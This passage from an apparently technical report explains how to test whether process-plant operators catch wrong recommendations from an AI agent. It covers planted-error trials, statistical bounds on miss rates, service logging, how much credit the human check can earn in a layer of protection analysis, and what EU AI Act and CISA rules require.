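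Operators should know that the advice may be wrong, but not how often or when. Managers need to promise not to use the results against individuals, or operators may reject any doubtful advice to protect themselves. Several sessions of correct advice should come before the first planted error. An operator's response to that error is the best guide to how they would respond on an ordinary shift, because afterwards they will be looking for more errors.

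The main measurements are:

- how many wrong recommendations operators reject before the action could do harm
- how many right recommendations they reject
- how long each decision takes, and how much time is left for the action to work
- how many important alarms they miss while checking
- what they know about the plant, using SAGAT questions in separate runs

To interpret how many wrong recommendations operators reject, we also need to know how many right ones they reject. If operators reject 12 of 30 wrong recommendations and 36 of 90 right ones, they have rejected 40% of each. They have stopped 12 errors, but rejecting 40% of all recommendations at random would stop as many on average.

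For each error that gets through, the plant should find out which stage of the check failed. Hunter and colleagues divide the response to an alarm into noticing it, keeping track of it as others arrive, diagnosing the cause, planning a response and carrying it out. The same stages apply to a recommendation. If the operator lost track of the recommendation, they need fewer alarms or a better display. If they read the right gauge but explained the reading away, they need a clearer comparison between the expected and actual readings.

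### How many errors to plant

A perfect score in a small trial is weaker evidence than it looks. If operators miss a share *p* of errors, the chance that they miss none of *n* independent errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 30 errors with no misses, this gives 9.5%, so the true miss rate could be nearly one in ten. Dividing 3 by the number of errors gives a quick approximation.

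| Errors planted | Errors missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 30 | 3 | 24% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

Few sites have enough operators for even the smallest of these trials. Staffing one console takes about five people, so each would have to face six errors to make 30. One operator's results are not independent of each other, because careful operators tend to catch more errors than careless ones. If the correlation between one operator's results is 0.2, 30 errors provide about as much information as 15 independent ones (30 divided by 1 + 5 × 0.2). The upper bound then rises to about 18%. Companies with similar consoles at several sites could pool their results.

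Far fewer errors are enough to expose a bad arrangement. If operators miss half of all errors, they have only a 3% chance of catching five out of five. A plant can therefore run a small trial and fix any obvious problems before paying for a large trial.

Rare errors are also hard to test for. If the agent gives a recommendation every 15 minutes and is wrong once in 100, a trial would need about 3,000 recommendations, or 750 hours of upset, to include 30 errors. The plant therefore has to insert errors more often than they would occur on shift, which makes operators more suspicious. Because people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, the trial is likely to overstate the share they would catch from an accurate agent, even if the trial includes many errors.

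A random sample can also leave out a rare type of error. If one in 30 of the agent's errors is of a type that operators never notice, a random sample of 30 errors has a 36% chance of containing none. It is safer to choose planted errors by type, with extra examples of the types that could do the most harm.

### What to log in service

The next step after the simulator could be to run the agent silently on the live plant. Engineers would record what it recommends, without showing operators, and compare this with what the operators did. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners from seven countries including its own, recommends moving AI to a live plant only after enough testing elsewhere. (Operational technology means the systems that monitor and control physical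 equipment.)

Once operators start using the advice, the plant should log enough to reconstruct each decision:

| What to log | What it helps to find |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, prompt and validator | Errors that began with an update |
| The readings the agent received | Faulty or missing instruments |
| The recommendation and the agent's earlier actions | Errors that develop over several steps |
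| Alarms, control moves and band at the time | The load at which checking breaks down |
| When the request appeared, what the operator opened and when they decided | Approvals without a check |
| The operator's decision and the plant's response | Wrong advice accepted and right advice rejected |

The agent's log should store the readings themselves, because the plant's historical database may not have them, as happened with the radar gauge at Toledo. CISA also advises logging the AI under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of a person or another machine.

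A new test is necessary whenever the trial no longer represents the arrangement in use, such as when a vendor changes the model, engineers change an instrument that the agent reads, operators take on more equipment, or a real flood exceeds the highest load tested. It is also necessary when operators' behaviour changes. For example, if operators opened independent evidence before 80% of decisions in the trial but do so before only 40% in service, the trial's catch rate no longer applies.

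Engineers should regularly review a random sample of accepted recommendations, because a harmless error may otherwise go unnoticed. If the plant assumes that 1% are wrong, the chance of finding three or more errors in a sample of 50 is about 1.4%. Three errors would therefore be a good reason to suspend the agent and test again. CISA recommends setting thresholds in advance for going back to systems without AI.

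### How much credit a human response can earn

Many plants count an operator's response as a safeguard in a layer of protection analysis. Analysts multiply the frequency of an initial failure by the probability that each layer fails to stop it. exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a paper from a safety consultancy, gives an example in which equipment loses its cooling water once every two years. The process design fails to prevent a release in 1% of cases, the operator in 20% and the relief valve in 7%, and the released material ignites in 30%. The expected number of fires a year is

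0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.07 × 0.3 = 0.000021

or one in about 48,000 years. If the operator never responds correctly, it becomes one in about 9,500 years.

The more common assumption is that the operator fails one time in ten. exida allows this figure only if the operator has ample indications of the problem, training in the response, more than 20 minutes to act, and relief whenever they stop monitoring the process. If any of these is missing, exida's simplified method gives the operator's response no credit. The method allows a failure rate of one in a hundred for a few responses that operators have practised until they are automatic, but exida describes this as rare.

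HSE's guidance on operator response covers the whole chain of sensors, alarm, operator action and the equipment that carries out the action. A plant may claim that this chain reduces risk by a factor of up to ten if it provides more documentation, training, maintenance and testing for the alarm than for ordinary ones. For a plant to claim more than ten, the chain must meet the standard for a safety instrumented system. HSE deliberately does not cover how reliable to assume the operator is. A factor of ten is therefore the most a plant can claim under the less demanding rules, not evidence that its operators achieve it.

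Critics say plants often lack that evidence. Atkinson writes that safety studies often claim the one-in-ten figure "without any real justification", and that there are few practical ways to measure how people respond to alarms. exida says even its assumed 80% success rate might be too high, because the alarms that matter most for safety tend to come during major upsets.

The figure is even harder to justify for an operator who is supposed to stop a wrong AI action. An alarm signals a problem, but a wrong recommendation looks much like a right one. *Alarm system management procedures*, an online summary of good practice, cites EEMUA's advice that the response to a safety-related alarm should be "simple, obvious and invariant". Deciding whether to trust an agent is none of these, because the right answer changes with each recommendation.

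The check must also be independent of the other protection layers. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety and Alarm Management* (2024) describes a protection layer as independent, specific to the hazard, dependable, effective and testable. An analyst might count the operator twice, once for rejecting a wrong recommendation and again for responding to the alarm that follows if they accept it. But an operator who has just approved an action may be slow to accept that it caused the alarm, so the two responses are no more independent than responses to two related alarms.

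An invented plant illustrates the effect of the choice of credit. Its agent makes 200 recommendations a year, of which 5% are wrong, and one in 50 of the wrong ones could cause a major accident, giving 0.2 dangerous recommendations a year. The automatic trip fails to stop the accident one time in 100.

| Assumed share of errors the operator misses | Accidents a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
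| 10%, the usual credit | 0.0002 | 5,000 years |
| 90%, the provisional figure for a flood | 0.0018 | About 560 years |
| 100%, no credit | 0.002 | 500 years |

A sensible risk analysis gives the operator's check no credit during an alarm flood. The plant loses little by leaving the check out, and the analysis then shows how much risk the automatic protection has to remove. In quieter periods, a plant could reasonably claim that the check reduces risk by a factor of ten if its own operators catch every error in a trial with at least 29 independent errors, the smallest number that puts the upper bound on the miss rate below 10%. The claim would apply only to the alarm loads and types of error in the trial, and the check would still have to be independent of the other layers of protection.

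### What current rules require

Neither the EU AI Act nor the guidance from CISA and its partners requires a plant to prove that human oversight works under load.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, detect malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and decide not to use the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, although knowing about the bias does not prevent it. The article does not specify the workload under which they must be able to do this, or require a trial that includes wrong recommendations.

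These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Legislators blamed the delay partly on late technical standards, which may still specify how to test oversight. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, adds that systems in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make theirs comply.

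Many refineries and chemical plants will probably fall outside the critical-infrastructure category, which covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. On McCann FitzGerald's reading of the Commission's draft guidelines, the company must also have official status as a "critical entity", and the AI must be a safety component. The July amendment defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. Under its preamble, systems intended solely to assist users do not have a safety function. An agent at a refinery could still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that falls under the listed safety laws and needs third-party assessment.

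Even for a power grid, it is unclear whether an advisory agent counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding and were published in May, before the July definition. In the examples in the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, software is high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions such as shutdown, but not if it warns a control centre of a likely outage. The Commission reasons that such a warning only gives the operator more options, and that a false one does not itself cause an outage.

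This reasoning depends on the operator not acting on a false warning, and a trial would have to establish that. A vendor could argue that its agent falls outside Article 14 because an operator makes the final decision, even if no one has tested whether the operator can catch the agent's errors.

The guidance from CISA and its partners, dated 3 December 2025, applies to critical infrastructure more broadly but is voluntary. The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They recognise that false alarms from AI can add to operators' mental load, and recommend training people to check AI output against other sensors. But they do not ask owners to measure how many AI errors operators catch, during alarm floods or otherwise.

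Existing rules on major hazards come closer to requiring proof. Hunter and colleagues report that HSE expects British sites to show in their safety reports that they check whether their alarm systems support an effective response. An inspector could reasonably ask for the same kind of evidence when a site names its operators as the safeguard against a wrong AI action.
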